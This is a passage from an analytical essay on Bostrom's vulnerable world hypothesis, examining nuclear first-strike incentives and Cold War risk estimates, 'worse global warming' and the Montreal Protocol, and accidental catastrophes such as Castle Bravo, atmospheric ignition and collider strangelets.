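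A gradual spiral appears when people act out of nervousness or rely on imperfect warning systems. In Schelling's example, a warning system can mistake attacking planes for seagulls, or the reverse. A side that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war by mistake, which gives the other side good reason to act on weaker evidence too.

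Suppose each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, then adds half of the chance it sees of the other side attacking. The probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent, then to 3.5, and settles at 4. If each side adds 70 per cent instead of half, the probability settles at 6.7 per cent. In the "safe first strike" scenario, this is above the threshold, so both sides now have a reason to attack deliberately. With secure second-strike forces and a threshold of 90 per cent, the same spiral makes accidents more likely but gives neither side a reason to attack. Ellsberg likewise suggests that mutual fear matters most when both thresholds are low.

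### When attacking brings a gain

So far, safety is the only thing either state could gain from war. Bostrom imagines technologies that would change this. New methods of manufacturing or energy production could make physical resources more valuable, or population growth could make farmland vital again. A state that had shown its willingness to use nuclear weapons might also find it easier to coerce others. Some scholars of international relations think that the declining economic benefits of conquest have contributed greatly to peace, though others disagree.

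Let L be 100 and c be 5, and suppose a state that strikes a waiting opponent also wins something worth 10. If both strike, neither wins anything. The table shows one state's net result.

| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −100 |
| **Strike** | +5 | −5 |

Each state now does better by striking, whatever the other does. Both therefore strike and end up at −5, although both would have been better off at zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners who each do better by accusing the other, although both would do better if neither did. The numbers include only what matters to the two governments, so they leave out the ruin of everyone else.

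In the earlier game, a state that trusts its rival to wait does best by waiting too. Leaders can therefore keep the peace by reassuring each other, for example by making their forces less suited to surprise attack. The prisoner's dilemma is a worse vulnerability because a state gains by striking even when it is certain that its rival will not, so reassurance fails.

Schelling shows that the dilemma disappears, and peace is again the best outcome for both sides, if a surprise attack is unlikely enough to succeed. In the example above, if a failed surprise attack is no better than simultaneous war, an attack must succeed more than half the time to be better than waiting. Secure weapons and good warning systems would therefore help here too, but the "safe first strike" scenario assumes that neither is available.

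### How lucky was the Cold War's outcome?

President John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at 1 per cent. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gives the two opinions equal weight, for an initial estimate of about 21 per cent. Lundgren then applies Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, because neither this crisis nor the others of the period led to war. The estimated chance of a deliberate nuclear war falls to 7.5 per cent for the Cuban crisis alone and 14.3 per cent for all the crises together.

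False alarms and accidents carried a larger risk, 34.9 per cent by the same method. The combined chance of nuclear war from the two dangers during the Cold War was 44.3 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Lundgren also calculates a broader figure of 60.9 per cent, which includes crises and alarms that might have happened but did not, and a conventional world war that turned nuclear. Bostrom cites Lundgren for the claim that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The broader figure supports this claim, but the narrower one implies a 56 per cent chance of avoiding it.

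Both figures depend heavily on one night in September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported an apparent attack by five American missiles as a false alarm without hard evidence that it was one. Lundgren counts the incident as the only known case in which the system mistook a mishap for an attack, even though Petrov reported it correctly. Without it, the risk from accidents falls from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent. When Lundgren halves or doubles all ten main assumptions, the broader figure ranges from 16.4 to 94.7 per cent. Many of these assumptions are personal judgments, so the calculation shows only that a high risk is consistent with the evidence.

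On the other side, the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war has been very low throughout. The peaceful outcome only slightly favors their view. Peace was 99 per cent likely if the risk of war was 1 per cent, and 50 per cent likely if the risk was 50 per cent, so the peaceful outcome alone favors the lower figure by about two to one.

Newer estimates have not settled the matter. The cryptographer Martin Hellman (2022) puts the risk that a crisis like that of 1962 would become a full-scale nuclear war above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, the chance of getting through ten such crises without one would be 35 per cent. Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 experts for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people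 by 2045. Ten million is about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, so a war that met Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent would be less likely.

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) asked 36 experts how imaginary crises that began with 25 deaths might escalate. In one scenario involving China, their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Small disagreements about each step multiply over a chain of events. Five steps with a 10 per cent chance each give a total chance of one in 100,000, while five with a 1 per cent chance each give one in ten billion. Nuclear war is also so rare that forecasters have almost no record to check their judgment against.

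Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* concludes that nobody can tell which of these subjective estimates is right. Hellman replies in effect that even a rough figure is useful, because a risk of one in a hundred million a year would be acceptable and 1 per cent a year would not. That is a fair defense, but the experts in the 2025 exercise disagreed by far more than the one or two orders of magnitude Hellman allows for.

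Bostrom's argument can hold even if avoiding war in the real Cold War took little luck, because it requires only that worse technical facts would have made war more likely. Lundgren's model offers some support for this. In the model, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis has a 14.1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war under the conditions of 1962, but a 36.9 per cent chance in the later period, when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning.

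Not every nuclear war would have met Bostrom's definition of devastation. Lundgren considers a war that kills 300 million people and one that, with nuclear winter, kills 3 billion. These are about 8 and 77 per cent of the average Cold War population at risk, 3.9 billion. The smaller war would have qualified only if it had ruined the world economy for over a decade or done comparable harm in some other way.

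### Why surveillance at home does not help

Preventive policing, Bostrom's main remedy for type 1, lets a state control the people within its borders. In type 2a the danger comes from the state itself, so even perfect control of its population would not change its reasons to attack.

Such control may even make matters worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Bostrom sees one way surveillance could help, by making arms-reduction treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it at least as plausible that stronger policing would add to the danger as long as states lack a reliable way to settle their disputes.

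### Friendlier states

A type 2a vulnerability may involve only two superpowers or a handful of states, so changing the motives of even a few governments could matter a great deal. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing people's motives does little against type 1 vulnerabilities, because a few remaining attackers may be enough to cause mass destruction.

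In the prisoner's dilemma above, a little goodwill might be enough to remove the reason to attack. The attacker gains 5 from a successful surprise attack, and the victim loses 100. If each government counted more than 5 per cent of the other's loss as its own, neither would gain by striking a peaceful rival. Both would then be back in a game where trust can keep the peace. Goodwill on one side only would not be enough, since the friendlier state would still expect an attack. A new government could also reverse the change and would still have the weapons.

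Bostrom also says that greater caution by one actor may achieve little. This may be too pessimistic when fear is the only motive for attacking. Schelling argues that a state can make itself safer by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because a rival that feels secure has less reason to strike.

### Global governance and the single point of failure

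The general solution to a prisoner's dilemma is a binding agreement. Ordinary treaties between nuclear rivals are hard to enforce. Schelling observes that the victim of a broken promise not to attack is already at war and cannot sue for damages. Bostrom therefore turns to global governance. An effective world authority could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and carry out the inspections needed to stop anyone from rebuilding them. It might also keep an arsenal in case a state tried to rebuild.

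Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once such an authority exists, which is almost true by definition, because effective global governance means the ability to solve such problems. Creating that authority is difficult, since a state with strong reasons to attack also has strong reasons to refuse inspection. During the Cold War all sides accepted that the threat was real, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars (at 2018 prices) on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A greater danger might make states more willing to cooperate, but Bostrom considers this a shaky basis for the fate of civilization, because negotiations can take decades and there may be less time than that once a new weapon appears.

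A single dominant superpower could impose the same solution, but in a world of "safe first strike", the quickest way to become dominant might be to strike first.

The main objection to a world government is that it would be a single point of failure. Today the citizens of a badly governed country can see alternatives working in neighboring countries. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and political progress could end for good. A world government would also be more remote from the people it ruled, which might make it less legitimate and more prone to bureaucratic decay.

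Bostrom weighs these concerns against the benefits of preventing wars, including smaller ones, and of lower military spending, but he does not claim that the benefits are greater. A world authority would need power only over conflicts that could devastate civilization, and states could keep control of everything else.

This limit addresses the fear that the argument would justify a world government with general powers. It does less to address the fear of capture, because an authority strong enough to disarm nuclear states would be strong enough to exceed its mandate, especially if it kept the only nuclear arsenal. The choice depends on how the risk of permanent misrule compares with the risk of a devastating war, and there is even less evidence about the risk of misrule than about the risk of war.

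## Type 2b: many small harms that add up to ruin

In a type 2b vulnerability, technology has reached a point where a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect of their actions devastates civilization if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", an alternative world where climate change is far more dangerous than it seems to be in ours.

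Something similar may have happened on a small scale. Bostrom mentions in a note that, according to the geographer Jared Diamond, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Archaeologists dispute Diamond's account of Easter Island.

### "Worse global warming"

The scenario changes several facts about climate and energy, mainly climate sensitivity, which is the amount of warming that follows a given increase in greenhouse gases. If climate sensitivity were several times higher, Bostrom writes, the world would face a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

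Fossil fuels could also be more plentiful and cheaper to extract, so that people burned more of them, while clean energy was more expensive and harder to develop. Greenhouse gases might build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rose sharply, so people would see little reason to cut emissions while cuts could still help.

Bostrom adds that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, may also have to be infeasible for warming to threaten civilization. Otherwise a few governments might be able to reverse the warming caused by billions of people.

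### Current projections

In 2019 Bostrom wrote that forecasts typically put warming between 2000 and 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C if the world took no significant action. The UN Environment Programme's latest annual report projects 2.8°C this century under current policies, according to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), a summary by IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the work. The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges for the next decade, and to 2.1°C if they also reach their net-zero targets.

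UNEP measures warming from pre-industrial times, and the world had warmed by somewhat less than 1°C by 2000. On UNEP's baseline, Bostrom's range would be roughly 4 to 5°C, so the current-policy projection is at least a degree lower. Part of the difference arises because Bostrom's forecasts left out the climate policies that UNEP includes.

Those policies have had some effect. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected when countries adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015. Bostrom's remark that efforts to curb emissions had achieved little globally is therefore less true now.

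But progress is uneven. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the projection for warming under current policies from 3.1 to 2.8°C, but new methods account for a third of that change, and the 2026 figure is no lower. The projection based on pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) attributes the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions.

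Actual warming has the structure of a type 2b problem. According to IIASA, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about 2.4 trillionths of a degree per person per year. Nobody would notice if one person stopped emitting, and stopping would be expensive. Governments have also pledged too little to follow UNEP's path back to 1.5°C by 2100, which requires a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035. Their pledges would achieve 11 to 15 per cent.

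None of this shows that warming will reach Bostrom's threshold, which is defined by deaths and lost income rather than degrees. Bostrom makes his imaginary climate much worse because the expected warming may not be enough to reach it. Still, that outcome can't be ruled out. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) describes a UNEP warning about irreversible tipping points, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet or of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward. These are real risks similar to the delayed feedbacks in Bostrom's scenario.

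### How small a temptation is enough

Bostrom uses a simple model to estimate how strong the incentive must be. In the model, almost everyone in the world can take a private action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income. The action also does a little harm to others, and if half the world's people take it, the combined harm devastates civilization. At X = 0 few people would take the action, but more would as X rises. Bostrom thinks the value of X at which half would take it is plausibly small, perhaps less than 1 per cent.

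A calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how much larger an actor's gain can be than the actor's share of the harm. Suppose that all 8.2 billion people earn the same, that half of them act, and that each gains 1 per cent of an annual income by doing so. Suppose also that world income halves as a result, which is roughly Bostrom's economic threshold. The world then loses 4.1 billion average incomes a year, or one for each act. Each actor bears only one 8.2-billionth of the loss from their own act, so the gain is 82 million times their share of the harm it causes.

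The choice is a prisoner's dilemma with billions of players. With an average income of 14,000 dollars, each act saves the actor 140 dollars, costs the actor less than a thousandth of a cent, and costs everyone else combined almost 14,000 dollars. If half the world reasons this way and acts, those people end up about 49 per cent poorer, and those who abstain end up 50 per cent poorer.

Only concern for others, or for the rules, would make someone abstain. In this example, a person would have to value a stranger's lost dollar at more than one cent of their own money. As evidence that many people don't care this much, Bostrom cites how little most people give to global charity. This evidence is weak, as Bostrom partly concedes, because people may sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good.

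The average of one income per act assumes that the harm grows evenly with the number of acts. If civilization instead collapses once half the population has acted, only one act makes a difference. Someone with no idea how many others will act has about a one in 8.2 billion chance of committing that act. Multiplied by a loss of 4.1 billion incomes, this gives an expected harm of half an income, which is still a good reason to abstain. But someone who is sure that three quarters of the world will act anyway has almost no reason to abstain, however much they care about other people.

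Bostrom argues that making people more altruistic would help only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose a dramatic moral improvement doubled the critical value from 1 to 2 per cent. If the action saved less than 1 per cent of income, too few people would have taken it to cause disaster even without the improvement. If it saved more than 2 per cent, half the world would still take it. The improvement prevents disaster only when the saving is between 1 and 2 per cent. If the saving were equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, that would happen in about one case in ten.

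Altruism could do more good indirectly. Bostrom notes that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger governance. Supporting a rule that binds everyone also demands much less of people than abstaining alone. In the example above, even a selfish person should vote for a ban, because it would cost them at most 1 per cent of their income and prevent the loss of half of it.

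### What types 2a and 2b have in common

Types 2a and 2b both depend on incentives that motivate ordinary people. Bostrom observes that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive a car or chop down a few trees chose to do so. Harm on that scale requires common motives such as money, status and convenience, while the common motive for a first strike is fear.

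Types 2a and 2b differ in how much a single actor can do. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, one government can devastate civilization, whereas "worse global warming" requires no such actor. Bostrom concludes that in the latter case one actor's decision to be more cautious would do "basically nothing", and reassuring a few leaders would not solve the problem.

States can make the problem more manageable by regulating their citizens, but Bostrom points out that a state able to enforce any environmental law may still prefer to let other states bear the cost. The strength of this temptation depends partly on the state's population. In the income example, a country of 82 million people, 1 per cent of the world's population, suffers 1 per cent of the harm its citizens cause. That equals what they gain, so the country would break even if it alone banned the action. India, with about 18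 per cent of the world's people, would avoid a loss about 18 times the cost of its ban. A country of one million would have no selfish reason to ban the action.

This is more hopeful than Bostrom's discussion, but it again holds only if the harm grows evenly. If other countries will cross a threshold anyway, even India's ban is wasted. Global governance, Bostrom's general remedy, would compel every state to do its part.

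### Cases that are harder to control

Controlling ordinary pollution does not require a surveillance state, because emissions take time to reach dangerous levels. The authorities can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. In the income model, a rule that nine in ten people obeyed would easily prevent the disaster, whereas stopping nine in ten people with a doomsday pathogen would be useless.

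In Bostrom's "runaway mob" example, a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and so grows larger and more formidable. Bostrom cites a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak for the underlying dynamics. Killing is too harmful to count as a "slightly damaging" action, but the example fits the definition if the action is joining, since each recruit adds only a little to the mob's power.

The incentive also differs from the one in the income model, where people gain from the action whatever others do, because people have a reason to join the mob only once others have joined. They can easily defy a small mob, but they have no real choice once it is large, and the threat of prison later will not deter someone who would be killed today for refusing. The police would have to break up the mob early, which is why Bostrom thinks such cases could require much stronger surveillance and social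 control.

Bostrom's more realistic version involves organized crime, which many states already struggle to subdue. An invention might make criminal enterprises much easier to expand or much more harmful. He suggests it could be "some clever cryptoeconomic mechanism design", meaning a system that uses cryptography and payments to let strangers cooperate without trusting one another. The suggestion is speculative, and he does not describe how it would work.

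Another variant fixes a weakness in "worse global warming". During the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, the air contained some 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 410 when Bostrom was writing. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to the gas, complex life, and therefore civilization, might never have evolved.

Bostrom therefore turns to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that are very powerful greenhouse gases per kilogram. Suppose that industry had found uses for them on a far greater scale, and that their effects on the climate had been dramatic but delayed. The Earth's past would have contained no warning, because CFCs do not occur in nature in significant quantities. By the time temperatures rose, whole industries would have depended on CFCs.

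### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

In reality, CFCs caused a different global problem, which governments largely solved. Manufacturers used CFCs and related chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, firefighting foam and hairspray. These chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, though no single can of hairspray made a noticeable difference. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty they later strengthened into a phase-out.

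The treaty has eliminated 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. According to a UN-backed assessment reported by MyJoyOnline, the ozone layer was expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was, at its worst, more than 25 per cent less severe than the 1990–2010 average, by the measure that the UN's weather agency uses (WMO, 2026). The hole also varies with the weather, so one mild year is weak evidence of recovery, but the agency credits the treaty with the longer-term recovery.

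Research on commons, resources that many people share and can deplete, helps explain this success. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed well, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started mild, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

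The communities Ostrom studied had at most about 15,000 members, so their methods do not transfer easily to billions of strangers. The Montreal Protocol avoided this difficulty because relatively few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, so governments could regulate those companies rather than everyone who used hairspray. Under the treaty, countries also report how much of these chemicals they produce and consume, and a country that misses its targets usually gets help before it faces penalties.

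The treaty also changed the incentives. In terms of Bostrom's model, cheap substitutes lowered X, the private gain from the harmful action, so people could give up CFCs at little cost. The Multilateral Fund, described in WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, helps developing countries meet their obligations. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty made it costly to stay out. None of these measures required people to become more altruistic or countries to form a world government.

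They do require continued effort. IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), which covers recent talks under the treaty, lists money, accessible alternatives, reliable monitoring and capable institutions as conditions for further progress.

In a note, Bostrom cites the Protocol as a success, in contrast to the world's poor record on global warming. It is good evidence that some problems of this kind can be solved even in the default condition, but the ozone problem was unusually easy. Fossil fuels have far more producers than CFCs did and are much harder to replace. Cheaper renewable energy is now lowering X for electricity, as substitutes did for CFCs. In "worse global warming", where Bostrom assumes that clean energy stays expensive, a treaty would work only if states accepted a real sacrifice for decades.

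## Type 0: hidden risks and accidental catastrophe

Bostrom defines a type 0 vulnerability as a technology that carries a hidden risk and whose discovery leads by default to "inadvertent civilizational devastation". Unlike types 1, 2a and 2b, it does not involve actors who want to cause harm or who gain something by risking it.

### What "inadvertent" means

Bostrom calls a disaster "inadvertent" if it comes from bad luck and not from a coordination failure, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "unintended". In a type 0 case, the main actors would have used the technology even if they had been able to coordinate, because they wrongly believed that its benefits outweighed its harms.

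Suppose every government knows that a new energy source has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the planet, but each uses it for fear of falling behind the others. If ruin follows, it is not type 0, even though nobody intended it, because a binding agreement would have prevented it. If the governments had instead studied the technology together, found no serious danger and gone ahead, the disaster would be inadvertent in Bostrom's sense.

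Bostrom adds that the people involved are normally responsible and give the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. The definition requires devastation to be the default outcome, so the danger must be large even though it looks small beforehand. Unlike the definitions of the other types, this one does not include the semi-anarchic default condition, and a world with excellent police and a world government could make the same mistake.

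### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. The heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, as they do in the center of the sun, and the energy released might keep the reaction spreading. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, and ordered further calculations. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton called the possibility "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

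The calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and it did not during the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Teller and two colleagues explained the reasoning in a 1946 report, LA-602.

The three physicists compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy with the rate at which hot electrons would radiate it away. Because air is transparent, this radiation would escape without heating the next layer, so the reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately made the extreme assumption that nuclei react whenever they collide. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extremely high temperatures, which only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have produced.

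The report concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but strongly recommends more research, because the argument is complex and lacks a good basis in experiments. It also mentions a remote possibility that a more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. It warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

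The extreme assumption made this a strong argument, because no later measurement of nitrogen could have overturned it. It gave less assurance about processes that nobody had thought of. The physicists were still asking for better evidence after the United States had exploded its first bombs.

### Castle Bravo

Another important nuclear calculation was wrong. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States detonated its first solid-fuel hydrogen bomb. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

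Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The evacuation of 154 Marshall Islanders did not begin until two days after the test. Their estimated whole-body doses, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, were 175 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) on Rongelap atoll, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik. The fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

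Bostrom gives the usual explanation for the error, which is that the designers assumed only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction. But fast neutrons can also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and tritium is an excellent fusion fuel. On this account, the lithium-7 supplied more energy than the lithium-6.

This explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The estimated rate at which it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern simulations at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original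 calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be known.

Bostrom's argument still holds after the correction, because it requires only that experts got an important calculation badly wrong. The case is now more worrying in one respect, since the experts also repeated a mistaken account of their error for decades.

The designers also mispredicted the yields of other tests in the Castle series. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists forecasts made before Castle Bravo for five devices that the United States tested that spring, and four of the five yields fell outside the predicted range. The Romeo test produced 11 megatons against an expected 4, and the Koon test only 0.11 against an expected 1. The designers were clearly too confident in their ranges.

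Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere, and he calls the alternative history "Castle Bravissimo". Because wartime rivalry complicates that case, he also gives an example from peacetime physics.

### "Surprising strangelets"

In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle physics experiment converts the whole planet into strange matter. The nuclei of ordinary atoms are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of strange matter is called a strangelet. If it had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing.

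This worry became public in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote to a magazine to calm fears that the machine would create black holes. His letter also mentioned strangelets, and although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", widespread press coverage followed. The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

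The four published their findings as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000). They considered black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Most of the review concerns strangelets, which would be dangerous only if four things were true:

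- large amounts of strange matter are stable;
- small lumps of it last long enough to do harm;
- the most stable lumps have a negative charge;
- collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps.

Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to believe the third or, especially, the fourth.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its limits

The reviewers also had evidence that did not depend on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, whereas RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The Moon has survived, so such collisions must produce dangerous strangelets extremely rarely, if at all.

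But when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products fly on at high speed and may break up before they can do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be almost at rest. The lunar figure is also for iron at lower energies than RHIC's, so applying it to gold requires some extrapolation.

Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space, some of which leave slow-moving products. Gas clouds forming new stars would sweep these up, and any dangerous strangelet among them would then destroy its star in a supernova-like explosion. Because supernovae are rare, such strangelets must be too. Jaffe and colleagues explain that this argument also has a gap. If strangelets decayed after a tiny fraction of a second, those made in space would vanish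 before reaching a star, but one made in a collider might still have time to start converting the Earth.

Another problem is that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if cosmic accidents typically destroyed planets every 10,000 years, the survivors would see an unbroken record of safety. Old stars and the other planets provide better evidence, because their destruction would not necessarily have destroyed us.

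This evidence does not cover vacuum decay, which would arrive at the same moment as the light that revealed it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most regions of space would not last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They infer that such natural catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They also use the Brookhaven review's claim that nature triggers these events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. The risk from accelerators is then at most one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

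The result is reassuring, but it shows how easily such estimates can change. Jaffe and colleagues had put the risk of vacuum decay over RHIC's lifetime below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The corrected limit is 10⁻¹¹ over ten years, about 24 orders of magnitude weaker.

The physicist Adrian Kent also disputed the correction, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a catastrophe can only strike a planet that already exists, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting any given time, so the risk cannot be inferred from the Earth's age. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and largely meet this objection by relying on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions the Brookhaven review supports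 a factor of only ten, not a thousand. That would raise the limit to one in ten billion a year.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent assesses whether such a risk is acceptable by multiplying its probability by the number of lives at stake. One published upper bound on the risk from RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁸, allowed for 120 expected deaths, and the most conservative bound from the Brookhaven reviewers allowed for 60,000. Kent calculates that to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

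### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All these limits hold only if the arguments behind them are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take account of this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total probability also includes the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

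Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion risk of catastrophe, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. The total is about 101 in a billion. The table keeps the calculated risk and the chance of a flaw fixed, but varies the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

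| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Flaw term, per billion | Total risk, per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 101 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | about 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | about 1 |

Lowering the calculated risk hardly helps when the flaw term is much larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the figures in the second row, lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ would reduce the total only from 101 to 100 in a billion.

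Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but its arguments can be long. The strangelet analysis based on supernovae takes about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere.

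It is much harder to estimate the danger if the argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000. To stay within that limit, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent, and they think it too bold to assume this without a specific argument.

There is such an argument for strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues stress that a gap in the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist, because all four conditions would still have to hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a one in ten chance of holding, the probability of all four would be one in 10,000, the figure in the example above. They are not fully independent, however, because physicists judge them all with the same incomplete understanding of strange matter.

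The formula matters most where someone has described how the disaster could happen, as Teller did in 1942. Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, doing something and not doing it seem equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This is their reply to the objection that the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world.

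### What caution and review can achieve

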